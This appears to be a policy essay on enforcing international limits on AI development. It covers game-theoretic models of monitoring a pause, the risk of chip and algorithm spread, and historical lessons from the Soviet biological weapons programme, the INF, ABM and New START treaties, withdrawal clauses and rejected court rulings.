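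Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threats would be useful even against a determined rival. They could push it towards less dangerous methods, and it would have to divert resources from research to protection. If it pressed on, other states would know its intentions. Delaying superintelligence is a more modest aim than preventing it, but a delay could still give governments time to negotiate.

The greatest danger is escalation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might use nuclear weapons in response to a severe cyberattack. China's leaders might choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war, and American leaders might expect them to. Hendrycks and Khoja say this danger comes from the race itself, and that agreed steps of escalation would reduce it.

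They are right that rivals could attack each other's projects without any such doctrine, but an open policy of sabotage would give both countries a reason to hide and protect their data centres. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack, only missile strikes would remain as a threat, which would be dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise concludes that such a standoff is stable only if each side can see and damage the other's projects. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to avoid protecting their AI projects too heavily, which a military that depends on those projects would find hard to accept.

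MIRI would draw the red lines earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Outsiders can monitor these more easily, but restricting them would deprive the world of some benefits of advanced AI.

### A response window that shrinks

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) calculates how much time a government would have to respond to cheating. This response window runs from the start of a secret advance to the point at which the advance becomes decisive. In the main example, a leader and a follower six months behind it agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months. Both continue safety research and keep adding chips. The follower then secretly resumes improving its AI.

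The follower improves through its own research and through diffusion, which is the spread of knowledge from the leader. At first, diffusion provides 81 percent of its progress, but it fades as the follower runs out of things to learn from a leader that has stopped. The follower therefore takes 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. If its own research runs at a constant speed a, the gap is G, and diffusion closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month, the catch-up time is

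ln(1 + δG ÷ a) ÷ δ.

In the full example, research also speeds up. Computing power doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. A follower that waits a year before cheating starts with the same AI but twice the research capacity. Its catch-up time falls to 8.61 months after one year of the pause and 5.74 months after two, although the visible gap has not changed. Inspections that took ten months to expose cheating would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

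Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, while one that keeps waiting as its rival advances gets 0.6. If the victim discovers the cheating in time, it resumes development and both get 1.0. For cheating to be no better than complying, the chance that monitoring reveals it in time must be at least (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 percent.

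If monitoring produces an average of m findings a month, the chance of at least one finding in w months is 1 − e^(−mw). This chance is 32 percent when m × w is 0.383. That requires 0.032 findings a month over 12 months, or twice that rate over 6 months.

Monitoring at rate m lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m. Pausing instead of racing raises it by 1.5, so each country will accept a monitoring rate of at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556. At that rate, the window must be at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months, which is the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls below this at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would lower each country's payoff by more than pausing raises it.

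| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader's rival also has a shrinking window in which to respond | 12.4 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cooperation is never possible |

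Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable to both sides. If monitoring costs half as much, the game stops applying at month 31.8, because so little of the pause is left that the leader will restart on schedule before a cheat can catch up. This does not mean that deterrence fails at that point. If monitoring costs twice as much, the critical window is 13.79 months, which is longer than the 12 months available even at the start.

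These dates depend on the values Gan chose for the payoffs, the monitoring cost and the risks of catastrophe, so they are not forecasts. Gan states that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The main example also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The monitoring cost leaves out the secrets that inspections might reveal.

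The general result is more robust: as long as both countries add chips while their AI models don't improve, a later breach takes less time to succeed. If an agreement also limited new chips, that time would shorten more slowly. Restrictions on a follower could help too. When Gan halves the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip controls might, the follower's initial catch-up time rises by 1.3 months. Halving diffusion, for example through better security at the leader's laboratories, adds 2.9 months.

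One reason to doubt the threat at the centre of the model is that Gan treats overtaking the paused leader as decisive. In the same simulation, a leader that waited out the whole pause would still be first to build AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. The breach would matter only if the follower could exploit its temporary lead.

Second, the leader has to be willing to restart. In the main example, its payoff is 1.0 from racing and 0.6 from waiting, so its threat is believable. But Gan also models a case where a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. For the first 6.1 months, the leader would rather let the follower advance than join such a race, so no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. By then, safety research has reduced the danger of a race enough for the threat to work, and cooperation can hold until month 10.4. Governments that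 fear AI enough to want a strict pause may therefore be least able to enforce it by threatening to race.

### Losing the ability to restrain AI at all

Gan's timeline starts with an agreement. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who works at MIRI, asks whether governments might lose the ability to restrain AI before they agree on anything, and lists 15 ways this could happen. For example, governments could lose track of chips, limits on training could stop working, companies could create catastrophically dangerous models, or political support for restraint could collapse. Barnett considers five of these ways almost impossible to reverse.

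The main argument is that training a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The developer can easily copy the finished model, and no one knows how to prove to another government that every copy is gone. Bombing the data centre after training would therefore not restore the situation that existed before the model was trained. Governments would have to monitor even small groups of chips to make sure nobody was using the model.

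Better algorithms could have a similar effect. Estimates of how much they reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 a year. A training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 120 in four years at the slowest of these rates, and fewer than 170 in one year at the fastest.

Barnett is more hopeful about deterrence, and counts its absence among the problems that governments could reverse. Leaders worried enough to halt their own AI development would probably be worried enough to punish others. But they would also worry about nuclear war, and Gan's high-risk case shows that fear of AI can make a threat to resume development less believable.

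Nobody knows how widely chips can spread, or how capable models can become, before restraint becomes impossible. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before there is a clear warning. They could require new chips to report their location, encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, and develop better monitoring tools. None of these measures would stop AI development. Barnett gives no dates or probabilities, and the argument assumes that governments will want very strong assurance, while governments willing to accept more risk would have more time.

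Barnett also wants to keep advanced chip production in a few places, where governments can watch it. China has little reason to help with that, because it would leave American allies in control of the chips China needs.

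## Secret violation: the Soviet biological weapons programme and other cases

Governments can punish only the breaches they know about. The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention from the day the treaty took effect in 1975, and no senior insider told the West until 1989.

### A ban without inspectors

President Richard Nixon ended the US biological weapons programme in November 1969, and the United States then destroyed its stocks. Britain, which had also given up such weapons, proposed a treaty to ban them. Moscow opposed it until 1971 and then negotiated the final text with Washington. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the two governments dropped the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspections.

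The convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, forbids members to develop, make, stockpile, acquire or keep biological weapons. Members may still keep germs for protective or peaceful purposes, such as testing vaccines, so the same flask of anthrax can be legal or illegal depending on its owner's purpose. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

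According to Leitenberg, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the existing Soviet programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, so Soviet leaders were already acting in bad faith when they signed.

Much of the new work took place inside Biopreparat, which the Soviet leadership set up in 1973 and 1974 and presented as a civilian drug and biotechnology enterprise. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, wrote that it had 52 sites and employed at least 50,000 people, and that perhaps another 15,000 worked in the Defence Ministry's own facilities. Civilian work never accounted for much more than 15 percent of any site's activity. The cover was believable because the country had a large, genuine industry that used microbes to make medicines and food supplements. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's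 Russia*, explains that officials guarded the programme even more closely than nuclear weapons, which no treaty forbade them to have.

Soviet scientists created anthrax that resisted several drugs and plague bacteria that standard tests would miss until the disease was advanced. Seven or eight factories were ready to start making thousands of tons of germs within a year of an order. Davis wrote that missiles carrying plague were ready for launch before 1985. But the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the programme, found that no one had finished or tested a germ warhead for the SS-18, one of the missiles Davis mentioned. The military's sprays and small bombs could reach Europe and Alaska but not the rest of the United States.

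### The deaths in Sverdlovsk

In the spring of 1979, maintenance workers at Compound 19, a military site in Sverdlovsk, failed to replace a filter in an air vent. Anthrax spores blew across part of the city and killed at least 68 people (Wampler and Blanton, 2001, *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*). Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, which was plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in the region. The KGB, the Soviet security service, reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records (*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*).

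A Russian émigré newspaper in West Germany reported an accident that October. American analysts re-examined satellite images and signals intercepts from that spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound. They concluded that the military had released anthrax, but the evidence was circumstantial. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to review the evidence. He was sceptical, and in 1988 he called the Soviet explanation "completely plausible". The Reagan administration had also accused Soviet allies of using a poison known as "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. Meselson had helped to show that this charge was unsubstantiated, which probably made him less willing to believe the sound accusation about anthrax.

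Meselson changed his mind after Russia let him visit the city in 1992 and 1993. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone stretching south, downwind of the compound. Meselson estimated that no more than a gram had escaped, which could have come from permitted defensive research, while American weapons specialists thought the release must have involved pounds. Outsiders who now agreed on the source of the anthrax therefore still disagreed about whether the release proved a breach.

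The programme continued after the accident. The Soviet government moved anthrax production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, where a new plant could make an estimated 300 tons of spores in 220 days.

### Exposure and admission

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the whole system. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) published internal documents that show how officials in Moscow responded. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested telling the West that it was investigating Sverdlovsk and offering to exchange some information. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict Moscow's past statements that it had never had biological weapons, and the Foreign Ministry backed down.

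The US and British ambassadors protested privately in May 1990. The next day Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry, sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a selective account of the programme. But Leitenberg considers it certain, based on Politburo papers, that Gorbachev knew the programme existed and was illegal, and that he repeatedly denied it to Western leaders. Those leaders and their officials raised the matter as many as 15 times in 14 months without success. Gorbachev was politically weak, and they also needed his cooperation on German reunification.

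Russia admitted the truth only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Its new president, Boris Yeltsin, who had been the party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, told President George H. W. Bush in February 1992 and repeated it in a Russian newspaper that May, saying that the KGB had privately admitted that "our military development was the cause", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Germ Lab Caused Epidemic in '79* (1992). Yeltsin banned the programme and promised American and British experts access to the military laboratories. Russian negotiators then stalled until the talks failed, and three of those laboratories have never opened to outsiders. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia again claimed that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive.

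Moscow faced little penalty for the breach. Western governments mainly protested and funded the conversion of former weapons sites to civilian work. The funding achieved more than the protests because it gave foreigners access to the Biopreparat sites and good evidence that the sites had changed.

### Why Moscow cheated

The Soviet leadership's records of the decision remain secret, so the best evidence comes from scientists who worked in the programme. Zilinskas, who interviewed many of them, attributes much of the decision to two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, wanted money for genetic engineering, where Soviet science was far behind after decades of official hostility to genetics. He warned that the Americans would use the new methods to make weapons. He reportedly said that the party would never pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". General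 Yefim Smirnov wanted to save the existing programme from colleagues who thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless.

Soviet generals could imagine using plague or smallpox to kill Americans who had survived a nuclear war, and several scientists believed the main target was China's huge army and population. A secret weapon cannot deter anyone, so Moscow gave up one of the usual benefits of an arsenal. In return, it could hope to surprise its enemies while appearing to keep the treaty, and it had a good chance of succeeding because there were no inspections.

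Many people in the programme also believed that the United States was cheating. Nixon had let journalists watch the destruction of American weapons, and in 1972 Soviet officials visited former weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres. The head of the delegation complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told Biopreparat's scientists that American work continued. Soviet officials suspected that it had moved to companies and universities, which the closure of a few known buildings could not disprove.

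American agencies had encouraged the suspicion. From 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed Moscow false information about American chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to suggest that the American germ weapons programme had secretly continued. According to Leitenberg, the National Security Council and the CIA learned of the deception only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by mid-year. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reported that Leitenberg and Zilinskas thought such stories might have led to a massive expansion of Soviet anthrax work.

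The false messages were probably not the main cause. The Soviet programme began in 1928, when no other country had one, and Soviet spies looked for the supposed American programme for two decades without finding it. The party papers obtained by researchers do not mention the messages, but they begin in 1986, so they cannot settle what leaders believed in 1971. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence probably knew the truth and did not pass it on.

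The two motives would have needed different remedies. If Moscow was mainly afraid, as in the trust game, thorough inspections of both countries might have reassured it. If it wanted a secret advantage, inspections could have helped only if they were likely to detect a breach.

### A visible radar and three secret projects

The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk stood far inland, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty banned early-warning radars because they could help guide a nationwide missile defence. The Soviet Union needed to close a gap in its ability to detect missiles launched from submarines in the north Pacific, and building near Krasnoyarsk was easier than building in the remote far north-east.

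The radar was too large to hide, and US satellites found it in 1983. Moscow lied about its purpose, saying that it tracked objects in space, which the treaty permitted. Washington declared the radar a violation in 1985, and Moscow admitted this in 1989. *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026) attributes the admission to political change in Moscow and gives American pressure little credit. That is probably too dismissive, since Washington had made further arms control depend on resolving the dispute over the radar. Still, the breach did not wreck relations. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) points out that the two countries agreed to ban intermediate-range missiles before the dispute was settled.

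In September 2001, The New York Times revealed three secret American biodefence projects. The CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet. A Pentagon agency had built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial equipment, to see whether terrorists could do the same, and had used it to make harmless bacteria. Another Pentagon agency planned to recreate a Russian strain of anthrax that might resist the American vaccine. Officials said they needed to understand these threats in order to defend against them.

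Whether this was legal depends mostly on the bomblet. The convention allows germs for protective purposes, but its separate ban on weapons and delivery equipment has no such exception. Critics concluded that building a bomblet violated the convention whatever the reason. US officials replied that the convention bans only equipment designed "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", and that test models without a fuse did not meet that description. No court or inspectorate has ruled on this.

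The United States had also left the projects out of the yearly biodefence declarations that members had made a political commitment to exchange. In July 2001 it rejected a draft agreement that would have provided inspectors for the convention, and officials told the newspaper that it did so partly to protect such projects. No member took the matter to the Security Council.

The American projects were tiny compared with Biopreparat, and there is no evidence that they were meant to produce an arsenal. But they show why a ban that depends on a project's purpose is hard to police. A foreign agency that discovered a secret bomblet, a hidden germ factory and a plan for vaccine-resistant anthrax would have had good reason to suspect an offensive programme.

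### Do authoritarian states cheat and democracies comply?

In a study published in August 2026 by the National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish US think tank, Dodge argues that authoritarian leaders break limits on weapons they think they need, and that they have no free press or independent legislature to expose them. Dodge thinks the separation of powers and relative openness of the United States make deliberate cheating "nearly impossible" there. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, likewise says that Moscow exploited an American habit of keeping agreements.

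There are many examples of secret violation. Besides the Soviet cases, Dodge describes how Nazi Germany announced that the battleship *Bismarck* would displace 35,000 tons when the real figure was 41,700. The British Admiralty's director of plans said that the main safeguard against such a breach was "the good faith of the signatories", and the Admiralty learned the truth only after the *Bismarck* was sunk in 1941.

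But some of Dodge's own evidence counts against this. Germany began breaking the limits in the Treaty of Versailles in the early 1920s, when it was a parliamentary democracy. Dodge writes that almost all its politicians, industrialists and military leaders supported the violations and helped cover them up. Elections and a free press did not prevent this, and in 1931 a German court convicted the journalist Carl von Ossietzky of treason for publishing evidence of a secret air force. American checks also failed when the FBI and the army misled Moscow without the National Security Council's knowledge, although the deception broke no treaty.

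An authoritarian government can also keep one treaty while breaking another. Under Gorbachev, the Soviet Union destroyed its intermediate-range missiles under American inspection while continuing its illegal biological weapons programme, which no one inspected. The chance of discovery can explain this difference, but the form of government cannot, because it was the same in both cases.

Democracies may also cheat less because they can more easily leave a treaty openly, as the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. This makes them more honest about which limits they accept, but not necessarily more restrained.

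There is much less evidence about China. Dodge cites US government concerns about China's compliance, including with the Biological Weapons Convention, and Trachtenberg points to China's growing arsenal and its wish to displace the United States. But building weapons that no treaty forbids is not cheating, and China has accepted few binding limits on its main forces. The pattern of cheating comes mostly from Moscow and Berlin, so it is a weak basis for predicting what Beijing would do.

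Counting known cases cannot settle the question, because the count leaves out violations that were never discovered. Secrets probably leak more easily from democracies, so the shortage of known American violations is some evidence that there have been few. But the United States spends far more on watching its rivals than anyone spends on watching its allies, and the State Department's yearly compliance reports are the US government's own judgement of itself and other countries. If Pasechnik had not defected and the Soviet Union had survived, a careful historian might still list the Soviet biological weapons programme as an unproven American accusation.

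Open societies probably make it harder to run a very large secret programme for decades, but small projects, such as the three in 2001, can stay secret for years in open and closed societies alike.

### What carries over to AI

A government that wanted to hide banned AI work would have better civilian cover than Biopreparat did. Biopreparat's sites did little civilian work, so a close inspection could expose them. A large AI company serves millions of customers, and a secret military project might use only a small part of its computers and staff. Much as the Soviet Union kept factories in reserve, a company can lawfully own enough chips for a forbidden training run, use them for ordinary business and switch them over when the government asks.

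Some AI work, particularly research on algorithms and adapting existing models for military use, is also as hard to see as work in a germ laboratory. Whistleblowers may not expose it quickly. If Biopreparat and the military laboratories employed on average half as many people as at their peak, their staff did about half a million person-years of work between 1973 and Pasechnik's defection. Most of them knew only their own part of the work, and they could not easily leave the country. American engineers are far freer to speak, but an AI project might need only a few hundred people.

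Suspicion over AI rules would be at least as strong as it was in 1972. China and the United States each have private companies that could continue work their governments claimed to have stopped, which is what Moscow suspected of American companies and universities. Researchers and companies that want public money also have the same incentive Ovchinnikov had to warn that the rival is already building a dangerous system. Secret defensive work would add to the suspicion, because a government that built a banned AI system to study the threat would look much like one that meant to use it.

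The main difference between biological weapons and AI is the equipment. Biopreparat could design and build its own fermenters, and the Nevada project showed that a small germ factory needs nothing special. Training a frontier model takes scarce chips and large data centres that satellites can often find. If a government broke a cap on large training runs, a rival could therefore probably see the site but not what was happening inside, which is closer to Krasnoyarsk than to Biopreparat. Moscow could argue for six years about what its radar was for, but a cap on computing would leave less room for that argument because it would apply whatever the purpose.

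## Open withdrawal and refusal of court rulings

The Soviet Union secretly violated the Biological Weapons Convention, although the treaty allowed it to withdraw on three months' notice. A government willing to withdraw openly can use such a clause. It can also openly refuse to obey an international court that rules against it.

### The withdrawal clause

Most arms control treaties since the 1960s let a member leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have endangered its "supreme interests". The wording comes from the 1963 ban on nuclear tests above ground. China had refused to join and was close to its first test, so American negotiators wanted to be free to respond. Nikita Khrushchev thought the clause was unnecessary because he believed any state could leave any treaty. The two sides settled on wording that described withdrawal as an exercise of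 national sovereignty. No member left after China tested its first bomb the next year.

The member that wants to leave alone decides whether events are extraordinary enough to justify withdrawal. It usually has to give its reasons and then wait, which gives the other members time to persuade it to stay or prepare for its departure.

| Agreement | Notice | Reason the member must give | Members that have left |
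|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | Extraordinary events | None |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 6 months | Extraordinary events | United States, 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 6 months | Extraordinary events | United States, 2019 |
| Landmine ban | 6 months, longer if the member is at war | A full explanation | Five European states, 2025–26 |
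| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months, longer if the member is at war | Extraordinary events | None |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | 12 months, after the first three years | None | United States, twice |

Governments insist on a right to withdraw because they cannot foresee whether a treaty will still suit them in ten years. A rival may cheat, or a country outside the treaty may build the weapons that its members gave up. Finke (2026) adds in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a state is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little freedom. Finke also compared existing security and environmental treaties and found that none set conditions for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mainly dealt with members that wanted to leave early.

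Requiring states to cite extraordinary events when they withdraw from a treaty has not stopped a determined state from leaving, but it can give other members grounds to object. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, blaming hostile American policy. The United States and many other members do not recognise the withdrawal.

### The INF Treaty, from 1987 to 2019

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could hit any capital in western Europe. The United States responded in 1983 by placing its own medium-range missiles there. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev ended this contest by signing the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear and conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but still allowed missiles on ships and aircraft.

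The two countries had three years to destroy the missiles and their launchers. By the 1991 deadline they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. They could keep the warheads and adapt them for other weapons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a US advocacy group. Inspectors checked each side's declared stocks in 1988. For the next few years they could make up to 20 short-notice visits a year to listed sites, while other inspectors lived beside a missile factory in each country. Inspections stopped in 2001 because the treaty provided for only 13 years of them.

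Russia then began to find the treaty a burden, because China, Pakistan and Iran were building missiles of the kind it had given up. Eric Edelman, a former Pentagon official, described Russia's complaints in a 2021 paper for CSBA, a US defence think tank. In 2005 the Russian defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, protested about the treaty to his American counterpart, Donald Rumsfeld. Rumsfeld joked that the United States would follow Russia out of the treaty, but that Russia would have to go first because the United States had already left the ABM Treaty. Two years later Ivanov told Rumsfeld's successor that Russia wanted to put the banned missiles in its south and east. Russia and the United States also invited other countries to join the treaty, but none agreed.

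Russia could have left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty by giving six months' notice. Edelman thinks it decided around 2008 to develop forbidden missiles instead. Leaving openly would have freed the United States to put missiles back in Europe and made Moscow look responsible for ending the treaty. A secret breach could give Russia the missiles while the United States still kept to the ban.

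The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 but did not name the missile, the 9M729, until 2017. American officials later explained that they thought Russia had disguised the violation by testing the missile in two ways. Russia first fired it well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some tests, and then fired it over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range. Russia acknowledged that the missile existed but said it could fly only 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it displayed a launcher and a missile container, neither of which could establish the missile's range.

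Much of the evidence is still secret, but the accusation does not rest only on US claims. The Netherlands said it had confirmed the violation independently, and all of NATO endorsed the accusation in December 2018.

Russia countered that American missile defence launchers in Romania could also fire banned cruise missiles, that the target missiles in American defence tests were themselves banned, and that armed drones counted as cruise missiles. The Heritage Foundation's *Russian Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* rejects the last charge, because the treaty did not cover drones and Russia had built the first armed drone after the treaty took effect. Edelman considers the Russian charges an attempt to distract attention.

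The charge about the launchers is more credible. In August 2019, about two weeks after the treaty ended, the United States fired a cruise missile from a ground launcher of the same basic type as those in Romania. The Pentagon said the system there was different. Still, the dispute was about what the launchers might be able to do, while Russia had already built and deployed the 9M729.

In August 2018 the National Institute for Public Policy (2018) urged Washington to leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, accepting that Russia might respond aggressively and that other arms control efforts might stop. The United States gave notice on 2 February 2019 (Atomic Archive, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*), and the treaty ended six months later. By then, two American administrations had spent more than five years trying to make Russia comply. China, which had never joined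 the treaty, gave Washington a second reason to leave. The head of US Pacific Command told Congress in 2017 that about 95 percent of China's land-based missiles would have violated the treaty if China had been a member.

When the United States left the INF Treaty, it gave up its legal claim against Russia's 9M729 missile and freed Russia to build more missiles openly. In November 2024, Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The United States gained the right to place similar missiles in Asia, but it had destroyed its old ones and needed almost five years to send a new launcher abroad, to the Philippines. Destroying the missiles delayed American rearmament far longer than the treaty's notice period did.

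### Missile defence, New START and landmines

The United States left the ABM Treaty because the treaty prevented it from building a defence against small arsenals. In August 1998 North Korea fired a long-range rocket over Japan. Bill Clinton's administration tried to persuade Russia to amend the treaty to allow a limited missile defence, but the talks failed. George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001. He said the treaty hindered protection against terrorists and "rogue" states, and did not accuse Russia of a breach. The withdrawal took effect after the required six months, and within days the United States began building interceptor silos in Alaska.

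The American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty seemed to do little harm at first. Vladimir Putin called it a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia's security, and in May 2002 he and Bush signed a treaty that would cut each side's deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. But Russia responded to the withdrawal by abandoning START II, a 1993 agreement that had never taken effect. It would have eliminated land-based missiles with several warheads, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). In 2018 Putin presented a nuclear-powered cruise missile and other new weapons as a response to American missile defences. He might have wanted these weapons anyway, but the withdrawal gave him a justification for them.

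New START ended without the United States or Russia withdrawing from it. The treaty took effect in 2011 and limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. It was to last ten years, with one extension of up to five, which the two governments used in 2021. Inspections stopped during the Covid pandemic, and in 2023 Putin "suspended" Russia's participation and demanded that Washington stop supporting Ukraine. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026), the United States considered this a violation but found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits. Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. It had thus stopped letting others check its arsenal but kept it roughly within the agreed size.

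In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for one more year. Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Washington saw the growth of China's arsenal, which the treaty did not cover, as the main change. US officials also objected that the treaty left out Russia's many shorter-range nuclear weapons. China refused to join talks on cuts and said the United States and Russia should reduce their much larger arsenals first.

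When New START expired, the United States and Russia lost a steady supply of reliable information about each other's forces. They can also now add warheads to missiles they already have. If each added as many as possible, both arsenals could nearly double, though the Federation of American Scientists thinks this highly unlikely. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, warned senators that Russia might add warheads faster. A few days after the treaty expired, the Russian foreign minister said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Hilotin (2026) reported in *'No winners in nuclear war'* that Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks in Shenzhen in November 2026.

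Five countries that border Russia left the treaty banning landmines because Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made them fear that they would be attacked too. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, and Finland and Poland in early 2026. The remaining members expressed "regret" but imposed no penalty.

Two of the five countries, Finland and Poland, had each destroyed about a million mines by 2016 to comply with the ban, according to *Leaving the Landmine Ban Treaty Puts Civilians at Risk* (Wareham and Lodenius, 2025). Poland now intends to buy almost 15 million new mines, and Finland plans to start making one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Wareham and Lodenius, who oppose the withdrawals, argue that the mines will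 endanger the countries' own civilians more than they deter Russia.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way. Under Article 20 of the treaty, published by the UN mine-clearing agency UNMAS, a member at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the war ends. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, and the other members replied that the treaty did not allow this. Ukraine has continued to make and use mines. The strict exit rule did not prevent this and only meant that Ukraine violated the treaty instead of lawfully withdrawing. The rule also gave Ukraine's neighbours a reason to leave while they were still at peace.

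### Two rulings that the losers rejected

In the early 1980s the United States armed the Contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and the CIA helped to mine Nicaraguan harbours. Nicaragua sued at the International Court of Justice in April 1984, three days after the United States announced that it would immediately stop accepting the court's authority over disputes with Central American states. But the United States had promised in 1946 to give six months' notice before ending its acceptance, and the court held it to that promise. The United States then withdrew from the case. In October 1985 it gave proper notice and ended its general acceptance of the court's authority.

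In June 1986 the International Court of Justice rejected the United States' argument that it was helping to defend El Salvador, and ruled that it had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua. The court ordered the United States to stop and to pay compensation, but Washington refused to do either. It vetoed Security Council resolutions calling for compliance, and Congress approved another $100 million for the Contras that year.

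US military aid to the Contras ended in 1988, but the ruling probably had little to do with it. Congress had turned against the policy, partly because officials had secretly funded the rebels with money from arms sales to Iran. In 1990 a US-backed candidate won Nicaragua's election. The new government wanted American aid and dropped the case the next year, and the United States never paid compensation. Lawyers still rely on the judgment in disputes about the use of force.

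China's case concerned the South China Sea, most of which it claims with a boundary called the nine-dash line. In 2013 the Philippines began arbitration under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which both countries had joined. China refused to take part, arguing that the dispute was really about who owned the islands and where the sea boundaries lay, and that the arbitrators had no authority to decide either question.

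The arbitrators said they would not rule on ownership, and in July 2016 they decided most of the other points against China. They found that China had no historic right to the resources inside the line beyond what the convention gave it. They also found that it had violated Philippine rights by building an artificial island on Mischief Reef and keeping Filipino fishermen away from Scarborough Shoal. Beijing called the award "null and void".

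China kept its island and military facilities at Mischief Reef, but within months of the award it let Filipino fishermen return to the waters around Scarborough Shoal, which partly matched the award. The new Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, had set the award aside and was seeking Chinese investment, so China was more likely rewarding him than obeying the arbitrators. After his successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., took a firmer line, Chinese coast guard ships fired water cannon at Philippine boats near the shoal. The award has had more influence on other governments. In 2020 the United States, which has never joined the convention, adopted the main findings as its own position.

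China and the United States each insisted that the judges had no authority over the case, although the rules each had accepted let the judges decide that question. Both governments later did some of what the rulings required, but for their own political reasons.

Both cases involved security or territory, so they offer little evidence of how the two countries treat other rulings. China and the United States have each changed policies after losing cases at the World Trade Organization, where the winner can retaliate. President George W. Bush lifted steel tariffs in 2003 as the European Union prepared to tax American exports, and China dropped an extra charge on imported car parts in 2009.

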